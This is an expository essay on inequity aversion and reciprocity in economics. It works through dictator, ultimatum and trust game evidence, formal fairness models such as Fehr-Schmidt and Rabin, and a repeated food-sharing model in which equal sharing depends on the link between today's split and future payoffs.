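# Inequity aversion and the link between sharing and future payoffs: theory and evidence on the role of reciprocity

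## Equal sharing, inequity aversion and the question of future payoffs

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to narrow the gap between it and someone else's. Economists and biologists study it because people, and perhaps a few other animals, often divide things evenly when they could have kept more. Business partners halve the earnings from a joint project, and friends split a restaurant bill down the middle. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) collect such examples in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* and add that, in laboratory experiments, typically 20 to 30 percent of people give a stranger half of a sum they were free to keep.

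People may also share equally without disliking inequality, because sharing today may raise their own income later. If that is why they share, equal sharing should disappear once today's split has no effect on future payoffs. A proof can show whether this holds for hypothetical players who want only money, but finding out what real people do takes experiments and fieldwork.

### Three games

Much of the evidence comes from three simple games that strangers play for real money. The games are usually one-shot, meaning that the strangers play once and have no later contact.

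In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a recipient, who makes no decisions. Someone who cares only about their own earnings would pass nothing. In *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a review of such experiments, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report that dictators give away 10 to 25 percent on average and that the two most common gifts are nothing and exactly half.

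The ultimatum game adds a veto, so that if the responder rejects the proposer's division, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept $2 out of $10, or even a single cent, because either is better than nothing. A proposer who cares only about money and knows this would offer the cent. Hardly anyone plays this way. Most offers lie between 40 and 50 percent, and responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, when Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the game in 1982, seven of 21 proposers offered an even split and the mean offer was 37 percent. A week later, with experienced players, only two of 21 offered half.

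Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the trust game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two players start with $10 each. The first mover sends any part of her $10 to the second mover, and the experimenter triples it. The second mover then chooses how much to return. If the first mover sends everything, she has $0 and he has $40; if he then returns $20, each has double the starting sum. But a second mover who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first mover who expects this sends nothing, so both stay at $10. In the experiment, 30 of 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average, according to EconPort's online summary of the study, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Of the 28 second movers who received more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, first movers ended up about 50 cents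 worse off than if they had sent nothing.

### Having less and having more

Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) distinguishes two kinds of inequity aversion and gives each its own weight in a formal model. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is a dislike of having less than the other person. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may be acting on it, giving up $2 to remove a $6 gap. Advantageous inequity aversion is a dislike of having more. A dictator who passes $5 out of $10 may be acting on that, giving up $5 to remove a $10 gap. Both kinds are self-centred in the model, meaning that people care only about gaps between their own payoff and other people's.

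People appear to dislike having less than others more than they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. For a given income of their own, people ranked outcomes much lower when the other person earned more than they did. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, but less strongly.

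Biologists call the same two dispositions first-order and second-order inequity aversion. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing*, report that monkeys, dogs and crows protest at getting less than a partner, while only chimpanzees seem to object to getting more. They also use "second-order inequity aversion" for the act of dividing food in half, even when the animal dividing it wants only food for itself. This invites confusion, so it is safer to use "equal sharing" for the act, whatever its motive, and "inequity aversion" for one of the possible motives.

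### Why an equal split does not reveal its motive

In the trust game, a second mover who holds $40 and whose partner has nothing may return $20 for different reasons. He may dislike having more than she does, which is inequity aversion. He may want to repay her trust even though he gains nothing by it, which is intrinsic reciprocity. If they are going to meet again, he may want to encourage her to trust him next time, which is strategic reciprocity. The experimenter can't tell from the $20 transfer alone which motive he had.

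In the ultimatum game, even a purely selfish proposer has reason to be generous. Based on past experiments, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) assumed that out of ten responders, three accept any offer, three insist on at least a quarter of the money, three on at least a third, and one on at least four ninths. Consider a proposer with $10 who knows these proportions but not which responder she faces. Offering nothing earns her $3 on average, since only three responders in ten accept. Offering a quarter earns $4.50, a third earns $6.00, and four ninths earns $5.56. So she offers a third, even if she doesn't care about the responder. If responders demanded more, she would offer closer to half. Roth and colleagues (1991) ran the ultimatum game in four countries and found that the most common offer tended to be the one that maximised the proposer's expected income. In the United States and Slovenia, that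 offer was half.

The dictator game is a better test because it removes the veto, but a dictator may still want to look fair. Andreoni and Bernheim review studies in which fewer dictators split equally under strict anonymity and more did so when they met the recipient face to face. They then ran a version in which chance sometimes imposed a low transfer and the recipient could not tell whether chance or the dictator had chosen it. As chance intervened more often, fewer dictators gave half, and more chose the amount that chance would have imposed. A wish to be seen as fair gives a reason for this shift, but a dislike of inequality alone does not, because any given transfer leaves the same gap between the two players as before.

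Habit may also explain equal sharing. Most dealings in ordinary life are repeated, and Binmore has argued that people carry rules suited to repeated dealings into one-shot games, where those rules no longer benefit them. Fehr and Schmidt partly agree. They accept that social norms from outside the laboratory affect play inside it, but they doubt that people confuse one-shot and repeated games, since players bargain harder as soon as they can build a reputation. Either way, an observer can learn very little about motives from a single equal split. The observer can distinguish them only by seeing whether the split changes when the situation does.

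### How sharing can pay later

A person with no interest in equality can still profit from sharing in at least four ways.

- The partner may return the favour, which is direct reciprocity: treating people according to how they treated you before.
- Observers may reward people who share, or punish those who don't, as in an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher in which dictators who gave away none of their 100 tokens lost 42 on average to penalties from a watching third player.
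- The partner may stay able to produce, and this state link (the effect of today's split on tomorrow's resources or abilities) works even if nobody remembers who gave what.
- Sharing may pool luck, so that each person's income varies less; *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes this as a type of social insurance with a small immediate cost.

Several of these can operate at once. Vampire bats sometimes share blood meals with unrelated roost-mates. Mazzolini and Celani cite figures that a bat fails to feed on about 18 percent of nights and may starve after two such nights in a row. A shared meal therefore keeps the partner fit to hunt the next night and evens out both animals' luck. Bats also form lasting pairs that help each other, so returned favours may matter too. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* describes partnerships among Maasai herders in East Africa, in which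 livestock owners give to each other according to need, again to pool risk.

### How much the future counts

Whether future payoffs justify a sacrifice today depends on how much they count. The discount factor, γ, measures this on a scale from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It can be the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff, so that with γ = 0.75 a dollar next round is worth 75 cents now. It can also be the probability that there will be a next round. The two interpretations are equivalent for someone who maximises expected money.

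Under the probability reading, the first round certainly takes place, the second does so with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ).

If the players roll a four-sided die after every round and stop when it shows a one, γ is 0.75 and they can expect four rounds. With a coin toss, γ is 0.5 and they can expect two. With γ = 0, there is exactly one round. If giving up $5 today brings in $2 in every later round, the sacrifice pays at γ = 0.75, where a player can expect three later rounds worth $6 in total, but not at γ = 0.5, where a player can expect only one, worth $2.

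People respond to γ, and more strongly with practice. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising γ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent among beginners, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth repeated game. In *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022) found that cooperation was 44 percent higher later in a session if most of the early games had happened to run long, even though the players knew the true probability. Players may therefore act on a slightly different γ from the one the experimenter announces.

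### Three ways to cut the link

The central question is whether equal sharing survives when future payoffs depend on chance and not on what one shares today. Mazzolini and Celani answer it for players who want only their own food, in a model where an underfed partner cannot gather. They find that equal sharing can be the best policy when the last split determines the partner's health, but selfishness is the only solution when health is wholly random.

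Three different changes tend to go under the name of cutting the link, and it helps to have a condition to check them against. Looking one round ahead, a player who cares only about money shares if

cost of sharing today < γ × (tomorrow's expected income after sharing − tomorrow's expected income after keeping).

In a simple example, a farmer has $10 worth of grain and his neighbour has none. The neighbour will be fit to work tomorrow only if the farmer gives him half the grain. His work has a 50% chance of yielding a crop worth $40, and the farmer has a right to half of any crop. Sharing costs the farmer $5 today and raises his expected income tomorrow by $10. Discounted at γ = 0.75, that gain is worth $7.50 today, so the farmer shares.

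If the farmer is leaving for good tonight, γ = 0, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero and the farmer keeps the grain. One-shot experiments are meant to create this case, and Berg and colleagues designed theirs to rule out binding agreements, threats of punishment and reputation from repeated play.

**A future that today's act cannot affect.** The farmer stays and γ is still 0.75, but a coin toss now decides whether the neighbour is fit, fed or not. The farmer expects $5 from him tomorrow either way. Since none of that money depends on the grain, the farmer again keeps everything. The link between the meal and the neighbour's health can also be only partly cut. The decoupling probability, η, is the chance that the coin decides his health instead of the meal. Feeding him then adds $10 × (1−η) to expected income, and with these numbers sharing is no longer worthwhile once η reaches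 one third.

Sharing can affect future payoffs even when those payoffs are random. In the farmer example, the crop fails half the time, but sharing is still worthwhile because the meal determines whether there can be a crop. Randomness may even be the reason for sharing, as when people pool risk. An experiment that pays its players by lottery therefore breaks the link between sharing and future payoffs only if the lottery does not depend on what the players did.

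A farmer who cares only about money makes the same decision whether he has no future or a future he cannot affect. Real people may not, because someone who will see the neighbour again tomorrow can still feel ashamed or worry about gossip. Deciding the neighbour's health by coin toss also removes only the link between today's sharing and tomorrow's health. A neighbour who is healthy by luck can still remember who fed him and return the favour. Mazzolini and Celani's players can't do this, because they respond only to the present state and not to past behaviour, so once health is random, nothing connects today with tomorrow. To remove that connection in an experiment with people, the experimenter also has to deal with memory and observers.

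A farmer who strongly dislikes being ahead of the neighbour would hand over the $5 in all of these situations, because the gap between $10 and nothing exists today whatever happens later. The useful cases to observe are therefore those in which a money-maximiser would keep everything. If people still split evenly in those cases, they cannot be doing it for future income, though habit or a wish to look fair could explain it.

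## Models in which people care about inequality or about intentions

Economists have modelled two motives, other than future income, that could lead people to share. In outcome-based models, people care how the money ends up divided, regardless of how that division came about. In intention-based models, they care whether the other person meant to help or harm them. The two kinds of model often predict the same behaviour, but their predictions differ most clearly when the division is random rather than chosen by a person.

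### Putting a price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt give player i, who earns xᵢ while the other player earns xⱼ, the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

When a person is behind, each dollar of the gap lowers her utility by α, the envy parameter. When she is ahead, each dollar lowers it by β, the guilt parameter. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. Someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less ahead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 would pay $1 to reduce the payoff of someone ahead of her by $1.25, and they think some people are like this.

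Suppose a dictator divides a pie of size 1 and passes on a share s, up to half. She keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so her utility is

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s.

If β is below 1/2, every cent she passes lowers her utility, so she gives nothing. If β is above 1/2, her utility rises until the split is equal, and she stops there because giving more would cost her money and put her behind. If β is exactly 1/2, she is indifferent between giving nothing, splitting equally and anything in between. The threshold is 1/2 rather than 1 because each dollar she passes narrows the gap by two dollars. With $10 and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her and the equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.25, keeping everything is worth 7.50 and the equal split is still worth 5.

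Now take a responder in the ultimatum game who faces an offer x of less than half. Accepting gives her x − α(1 − 2x). Rejecting gives her 0. She therefore accepts only if

x ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1 she insists on at least a third of the pie, with α = 0.5 on a quarter and with α = 4 on four ninths. The threshold stays below a half however large α gets. It doesn't depend on β, and the dictator's decision doesn't depend on α, so we can't infer from someone's rejection of $2 out of $10 whether she would share $10 of her own.

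The formula predicts that dictators will give either nothing or half, but many dictators in experiments give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest changing the formula so that each extra dollar of a person's lead bothers them more as the lead grows. A dictator may then give something, but less than half.

### Guilt and the future together

The farmer from the previous section shows how guilt combines with a future payoff. Giving away half of his $10 of grain costs him $5 and, at γ = 0.75, brings him an expected $7.50 × (1 − η). Here η is the decoupling probability. If he cares only about money, he stops sharing at η = 1/3.

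Give the farmer some guilt. Sharing also removes a $10 gap, which is worth 10β to him, so the net cost of sharing falls to 5 − 10β. He now shares as long as 5 − 10β < 7.5(1 − η), which means until

η = (1 + 4β)/3.

He and the neighbour split any crop equally, so there is no inequality between them tomorrow. With β = 0.25, he shares until η reaches two thirds. With β above 1/2, he shares even when η = 1 and the meal has no effect.

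A farmer with β = 0.25 dislikes being ahead and gives up some of his own payoff to avoid it over a wide range of η, yet he behaves like a selfish farmer once the link is gone. If equal sharing collapses in an experiment when chance replaces the link, this implies that β was below 1/2, but not that it was zero. In a mixed population, sharing should also decline gradually as η rises, because different people would stop at different points.

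Competition can also hide inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several proposers bid for one responder, who can take only the highest offer. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by bidding low, because another proposer will then win. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the responder ends up with the whole pie whatever the values of α and β. When Roth and colleagues ran this game with nine proposers in four countries, offers reached that outcome after about five or six rounds.

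### Shares, totals and the worst-off

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, start from a slightly different premise: people care about their own money and about their relative standing. In their model, a player compares her payoff with the group's total, and for any given amount of money she likes best to have exactly an average share. A simple two-player version gives someone who keeps a fraction k of a pie worth c dollars the utility

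a·c·k − (b/2)(k − 1/2)²,

where a is the weight on money and b the weight on standing. A dictator with these preferences keeps k = 1/2 + ac/b. If the pie is $10, a is 1 and b is 50, she keeps 70 percent. Generous gifts short of half therefore come out naturally, which is an advantage over the basic Fehr-Schmidt formula.

The disadvantage is that she never gives exactly half unless she puts no weight on money. Near equality, keeping slightly more than half brings in money and barely reduces her satisfaction with her relative standing. Fehr and Schmidt, who knew an early version of the model, objected that it also rules out equal offers in the ultimatum game unless enough responders would reject anything less, although half is typically the most common offer. In their own formula, the first dollar of advantage hurts as much as the tenth, which creates a kink at equality and makes an exactly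 equal split attractive.

With more than two players, the models also make different predictions about whom people will punish. Suppose four people have $10 each, and every dollar put in a common pot pays each of them 40 cents. Three people put in everything and one puts in nothing. The contributors end with $12 each and the free rider with $22, so the average is $14.50. A contributor who compares herself with the average can improve her standing as much by fining another contributor as by fining the free rider. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, she compares herself with each person separately, so she has a reason to fine the free rider but not the other contributors.

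Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, questioned whether people care about the gap between payoffs. In the basic version of their model, a person puts weight 1 − λ on her own money and λ on a social goal. The social goal puts weight w on the payoff of whoever has least and 1 − w on the total. In a dictator game the total is fixed, so giving a dollar to a poorer player lowers the dictator's utility by 1 − λ and raises it by λw. She splits equally if λ(1 + w) is at least 1. If she cares only about the total (w = 0), she keeps everything unless she puts no separate weight on her own money (λ = 1).

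A concern for the worst-off can produce the same equal split as guilt, but Charness and Rabin's model and inequity aversion predict different choices when equality is wasteful. In one of their games, the chooser received 400 either way and decided whether the other player got 400 or 750. An inequity-averse chooser picks 400, since 750 would put her behind, but about two thirds of choosers picked 750. Charness and Rabin's basic model cannot explain why responders reject ultimatum offers, because a rejection lowers the responder's own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. They explain rejections by adding reciprocity, under which people withdraw their goodwill from someone who has behaved badly.

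### Measuring kindness

Reciprocity is the whole of the model in Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. His players help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and they judge kindness by what the other person could have done instead. To put a number on it, Rabin first defines an equitable payoff: the midpoint between the most and the least that a player could receive, leaving out wasteful outcomes (those where someone could have gained at nobody's expense). Kindness is then

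(what I give you − your equitable payoff) / (the most I could give you − the least I could give you).

A player's utility is her own money, plus the kindness she believes she is receiving multiplied by one plus the kindness she shows.

Rabin's prisoner's dilemma has a scale X, so that the stakes can grow or shrink. If both players cooperate, each gets 4X. If both defect, each gets X. A lone defector gets 6X and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose Ann expects Bob to cooperate. She can give him 4X by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so his equitable payoff is 2X. Her kindness is (4X − 2X)/4X = 1/2 if she cooperates and −1/2 if she defects. If Bob expects Ann to cooperate as well, his own cooperation has a kindness of 1/2 by the same sum. Her utility is then

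- 4X + 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 4X + 0.75 if she cooperates,
- 6X + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 6X + 0.25 if she defects.

She cooperates if X is below 1/4 and defects for the money at higher stakes. Rabin doesn't fix the units, so the exact cut-off means little, but he does intend people to sacrifice less for fairness as it gets more expensive. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any stakes. If each expects the other to defect, each sees the other's kindness as −1/2 and is happy to be unkind in return. Someone with a fixed concern for Bob's welfare wouldn't switch to defecting because she expected him to defect. If she is willing to give up 2X to bring him 4X when he cooperates, she should be even more willing to give up X to bring him 5X when he defects.

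Rabin then takes away Bob's option to defect. Bob still cooperates, and Ann has the same options and payoffs as before. But the most and the least that Bob could give her are now equal, so Rabin sets his kindness at zero. Ann therefore has no kindness to return, and she defects however large or small the stakes are.

The model covers only two players who move at the same time, and it makes wrong predictions when applied to sequential games. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the model allows the second mover to cooperate even after a defection and rules out cooperating only in return for cooperation. Experiments find nearly the reverse. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, solved this by letting players revise their view of each other's intentions after every move. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A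 Theory of Reciprocity*, combined intentions with outcomes. Their players judge kindness by the payoff gap, then discount it if the other person had no real choice. The discount can be partial, so a player may still resent an unequal result that nobody intended, but less than an intended one. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents gratitude and resentment more simply, using a single positive or negative number for a player's emotional state.

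### Removing the future, and removing the chooser

None of these formulas contains γ. Reciprocity here is intrinsic, which *Why social preferences matter* also distinguishes from strategic reciprocity, so a second mover in a one-shot trust game may still return a kindness. In a dictator game, the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind, so a dictator who cares only about money and intentions keeps everything. An equal split in a one-shot dictator game therefore counts against a purely intention-based model, while a generous return in a one-shot trust game fits both inequality-based and intention-based models.

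When a random device replaces the proposer in an ultimatum game, an unequal offer is just as unequal, but nobody has been unkind.

| Model | Dictator game with no future | Low ultimatum offer drawn by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Half if β is above 1/2, otherwise nothing | Responder rejects as often as before |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | Less than half | Responder rejects as often as before |
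| Charness and Rabin, basic version | Half if concern for the worst-off is strong enough | Responder accepts, as she always does |
| Rabin; Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Nothing | Responder accepts |
| Falk and Fischbacher | Less than half, possibly nothing | Responder rejects less often |

Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Blount in which some responders rejected unequal offers even from a random device, but demanded more when a person had made the offer. This result best fits a mixture of concern about inequality and concern about intentions. Fehr and Schmidt can accommodate it by treating α and β as a summary of everything that makes people react to inequality, including how they read intentions. α may then be lower when a random device makes the offer. But under this interpretation, the formula no longer predicts that behaviour will stay the same when a random device replaces the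 person.

Stringhi (2026) ran a game at Bocconi University in Milan that can be used to compare the families of models on the same payoffs. Player A can stop, in which case both get €4, or continue. If A continues, player B either shares, so that both get €8, or takes €11 and leaves A with nothing. With Fehr-Schmidt preferences, sharing is worth 8 to B and taking is worth 11 − 11β, so B shares if β is at least 3/11, or about 0.27. This threshold is the same whether A chose to continue or a coin decided for her.

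With Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's preferences, B's choice can depend on whether A or a coin made A's choice. Kindness is measured in money, as the amount a player gives above or below the midpoint of what they could have given. If A continued expecting B to share, she gave him €8 where she could have given him €4, so her kindness is 2. B's kindness is 4 if he shares and −4 if he takes. If Y is his sensitivity to reciprocity, sharing is worth 8 + 8Y to him and taking is worth 11 − 8Y, so he shares if Y is at least 3/16. If a coin made A's choice, her kindness is zero and B takes the €11, however large Y is.

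Stringhi varied the payoffs instead of using a coin. In a second version he doubled A's payoffs, so that she got €8 for stopping and €16 if B shared, and kept B's the same. Sharing now leaves B €8 behind, so an inequity-averse B shares only if β, which measures the discomfort of being ahead, is at least (3 + 8α)/11. The other motives should make sharing more common, because it does A more good than before. B needs only half as much sensitivity to reciprocity to share, and a B who cares about the total payoff has more reason to do so. Stringhi also showed that guilt aversion, a reluctance to disappoint the other person's expectations, should not make sharing rarer. Yet sharing fell from 44 to 20 percent. Only 32 people decided as B in each version, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is hard to explain without a dislike of being behind.

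### The quarrel over fit

To make predictions from the formula, one needs to know how α and β are distributed across people. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α to match the thresholds of ultimatum responders described in the previous section. For β they worked back from proposers' offers and assumed that 30 percent of people have β = 0, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. They then tested the same distributions on other games. For a four-person public-good game like the one above but without fines, they predicted that nearly everyone would contribute nothing, and 73 percent of players did so. With fines, they calculated that about 61 percent of groups contain the people needed to enforce full cooperation. In the experiment they used for comparison, roughly 80 percent of players cooperated fully.

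In *Experimental economics: Where next?* (2010), Binmore and Shaked argued that the ultimatum data don't determine the distribution on which the other predictions rest, so Fehr and Schmidt could pick convenient values, and that the two had claimed far too much for the resulting fit. They also objected that later applications of the model used a different distribution. In *On inequity aversion: A reply to Binmore and Shaked* (2010), Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge, arguing that the original exercise only had to show that one plausible distribution was consistent with several games, and that the later distribution simplified the original one. Their 1999 paper had called the test "rather crude" and asked for new experiments, which gives their reply some support.

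The critics are more convincing on the public-good game with fines. An offer of half shows only that the proposer's β is above 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt's condition for enforcing cooperation in that game requires a β of at least 0.6, exactly the value they assigned. A value of 0.55 would have fitted the ultimatum offers equally well, but no group would then have met the condition. The 61 percent also depends on the same people having high α and high β. If the two traits were independent, the figure would be roughly a quarter.

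This doesn't affect the broader claim that inequity-averse people behave fairly in bargaining and selfishly in markets, because the market result holds for any α and β. But it also means that the market data aren't evidence for inequity aversion, since a model with only selfish players predicts them just as well.

### What the estimates show

Fehr and Schmidt had proposed, among other new experiments, putting the same people through several games to see whether the α and β inferred from one game predict behaviour in another. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) did this with 72 participants, none of them economists. Everyone played four games, with £20 at stake in each, and learned the results only at the end, when a random draw picked one game for payment.

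Blanco and colleagues estimated each person's α from the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game. To estimate β, they gave people a list of choices. In each, a person could keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or have both players receive an equal amount, which ranged from £0 to £20. Someone who is indifferent between the £20 and an equal payment of £k has β = 1 − k/20, so a person for whom £8 each is just enough has a β of about 0.6. These estimates can be used to predict behaviour in other games. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, a second mover whose partner has cooperated can cooperate too, which gives each player £14, or defect, which gives the second mover £17 and the partner £7. Under the formula, cooperation is worth 14 and defection is worth 17 − 10β, so anyone with a β above 0.3 should cooperate.

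The model predicted the behavior of the group as a whole reasonably well, but it often failed for individuals. How inequity-averse someone was in the first two games did little to predict what she did in the others. If 40 percent of people have a high β and 40 percent behave generously in another game, the totals match even if they are largely different people. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. This is a problem for the view that α and β are stable traits, like height or patience.

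Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates from 40 articles and gave more weight to the more precise ones. They put the mean α at 0.47 and the mean β at 0.33, with a 95 percent probability that α's mean lies between 0.30 and 0.64 and the same probability that β's lies between 0.27 and 0.40. They found no compelling evidence that selective publication had produced these averages. But the estimates vary a lot. Around 40 percent of those for α are zero or negative, α exceeds β in only about 40 percent of the pairs, and the correlation between the two is close to zero (0.04), which undercuts the calculation about fines.

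The most informative split is by type of task. The average α is 0.63 in games where the other player also makes decisions, but 0.12 when one person chooses between divisions. The median in those individual choices is slightly below zero, so the typical estimate implies a slight preference for others being further ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as a sign that α in strategic games captures reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality. If they are right, a good part of what looks like envy in the ultimatum game is resentment of the proposer, and it should fade when no proposer is to blame. By contrast, β averages 0.31 in individual choices and only 0.11 in strategic games, so the dislike of being ahead doesn't seem to depend on having someone to repay.

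*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews the wider literature, including reciprocity, guilt aversion and the wish to look good to oneself and others. A version that Fehr circulated as a discussion paper describes purely self-interested people as a minority. Most people could still keep everything in a one-shot dictator game. A β of 0.33 is well above zero but well below the 1/2 that an equal split requires, so in this model people who give a stranger half have an unusually strong dislike of being ahead. A farmer with the average β would feed his neighbour until η reached about 0.77, and would then keep the grain.

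## A model in which equal sharing pays until chance breaks the link

The farmer in the last two sections looked only one round ahead and had a right to half of whatever his neighbour grew. Mazzolini and Celani drop both simplifications. In their model, two players meet repeatedly, either may get the food, and whoever gets it decides how to divide it.

### How a round works

Every round has the same four steps.

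1. Chance makes one player the proposer and the other the bystander. Player 1 becomes the proposer with probability q = (1 + s)/2. The number s lies between −1 and 1 and measures how unevenly the role falls. At s = 0 a coin toss decides, and at s = 0.8 player 1 is the proposer 90 percent of the time.
2. The proposer goes out to gather. A healthy proposer returns with a units of food, an exhausted one with nothing.
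3. The proposer divides the food, either in half or by keeping a(1 + δ)/2 and leaving a(1 − δ)/2. There are no other options. The inequity strength, δ, is above 0 and at most 1, and at δ = 1 a selfish proposer keeps everything.
4. Both players eat. Anyone who received at least θ units is healthy in the next round, and anyone who received less is exhausted.

Each player tries to maximise her own expected food over all rounds, discounted by γ per round. Her choices depend only on the current state, which is who the proposer is and whether that player is healthy. The state leaves out the bystander's current health because a player's health in the next round depends only on what she eats in this one.

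The running example uses a = 10, θ = 5 and δ = 0.5. The proposer then chooses between a 5–5 split, which keeps both players healthy, and a 7.5–2.5 split, which leaves the bystander exhausted.

### The price of a hungry partner

Mazzolini and Celani solve the model with Bellman equations, which set the value of each state equal to today's food plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. A shorter way to reach the main result is to check only whether a player can gain by departing from a plan once and then returning to it. In a discounted game like this one, a plan is a best reply if no such departure benefits the player.

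If both players always share equally, both stay healthy and each gets a/2 in every round. The stream is worth

a/2 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = a/[2(1 − γ)],

or 20 units in the running example if γ is 0.75.

Now player 1, as proposer, keeps the larger share once. She gains aδ/2, which is 2.5 units, and player 2 is exhausted. If she is the proposer again in the next round, no harm follows. She gathers as usual, shares, and player 2 recovers. But with probability 1 − q the next proposer is player 2. He brings back nothing, neither of them eats, and from then on both are too exhausted to gather. Player 1 has lost the whole stream from that round onwards. Sharing is therefore better if

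aδ/2 < γ(1 − q) × a/[2(1 − γ)].

In the running example with s = 0, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.75 × 0.5 × 20 = 7.5, so she shares.

Solving for γ gives γ > 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ). The condition for player 2 is the same with the sign of s reversed. Both conditions have to hold, and the harder one to meet belongs to the player who gathers more often, since that player needs a healthy partner less. Equal sharing by both players therefore requires

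γ > 2δ/(1 − |s| + 2δ).

The amount of food, a, cancels out of the condition. Equivalently, the expected number of later rounds, γ/(1 − γ), must exceed 2δ/(1 − |s|). When the roles are split evenly and δ = 0.5, the players need to expect more than one later round, so the threshold for γ is 0.5. With the same split, if a selfish proposer can keep everything (δ = 1), they need to expect more than two, and the threshold is 2/3. As γ approaches 1, equal sharing becomes the best policy for any δ and any s, except when one player does all the gathering.

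A γ above the threshold doesn't guarantee sharing, though. In the running example at γ = 0.75, it is also an equilibrium for both players to keep the larger share every time. If player 2 will leave player 1 only 2.5 units whenever he gathers, keeping him healthy is worth just 1.5 units to player 1, and she would have to give up 2.5 to do it. In this selfish equilibrium, the proposer can expect 12 units in total and the bystander 4, against 20 each if they share. With s = 0 and δ = 0.5, it exists at every γ below 1.

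Where both equilibria exist, Mazzolini and Celani compare payoffs and count sharing as the optimal strategy because it gives both players more. This is a sensible way to judge what is best for the pair, but it doesn't explain how the pair would come to share. The model is appealing partly because animals might learn these strategies by trial and error within a lifetime, without needing to evolve them. But an animal that tried sharing while its partner continued to keep the larger portion would, on average, lose food.

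### When one player gathers more often

Uneven roles can produce a third outcome, which Mazzolini and Celani call exploitation. The player who gathers more often keeps the larger share, and the other player splits equally on the rare occasions when he gets to choose.

Let player 1 be the proposer 90 percent of the time (s = 0.8), and keep δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.75. A healthy partner is now worth little to her, because he will gather only one time in ten. Keeping gains her 2.5 units today, while feeding him would bring her about 1.7, so she keeps. If player 2 takes 7.5 units and leaves her exhausted, there is a 90 percent chance that she is the next proposer and brings back nothing. If he feeds her, he can keep receiving her leftovers of 2.5 units a round until he becomes the proposer while exhausted, when the food runs out for both. The leftovers are worth about 5.2 units to him, more than the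 2.5 he gives up by feeding her.

In general, the less frequent gatherer shares if γq is greater than δ. Written in terms of s, exploitation by player 1 occurs when

2δ/(1 + s) < γ < 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ).

With these numbers, exploitation occurs when γ is between 0.56 and 0.83. Below 0.56 both players are selfish, and above 0.83 both share. The range is empty unless s is greater than δ. If |s| is no greater than δ, the players go straight from selfishness to equal sharing as γ rises. Exploitation also disappears at δ = 1, because a bystander who gets no leftovers has no reason to keep the other player fed.

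The paper's abstract describes exploitation as working "for the satisfaction of both players", but this is true only in the sense that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. When player 2 is the proposer, he can expect about 11 units in total, compared with 20 if both shared. He still splits equally because his own future payoff depends on it. Player 1 can expect about 23 units when she is the proposer, so she has no reason to change.

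### Enough food, but not too much

The incentive to share depends on one fact about food: half a meal keeps the bystander healthy and the selfish leftover does not. In symbols, θ must be at most a/2 and more than a(1 − δ)/2, or

1 − δ < 2θ/a ≤ 1.

With θ = 5 and δ = 0.5, equal sharing can pay only if the proposer brings back at least 10 units of food but fewer than 20. With 9 units, an equal split gives each player 4.5 and leaves both exhausted, so the proposer gains nothing later by giving food away. With 20, a selfish proposer still leaves the partner 5 units, enough to stay healthy, so selfishness does little harm and the proposer may as well take the extra food. Mazzolini and Celani show that outside this range selfishness is optimal whatever the values of γ and s.

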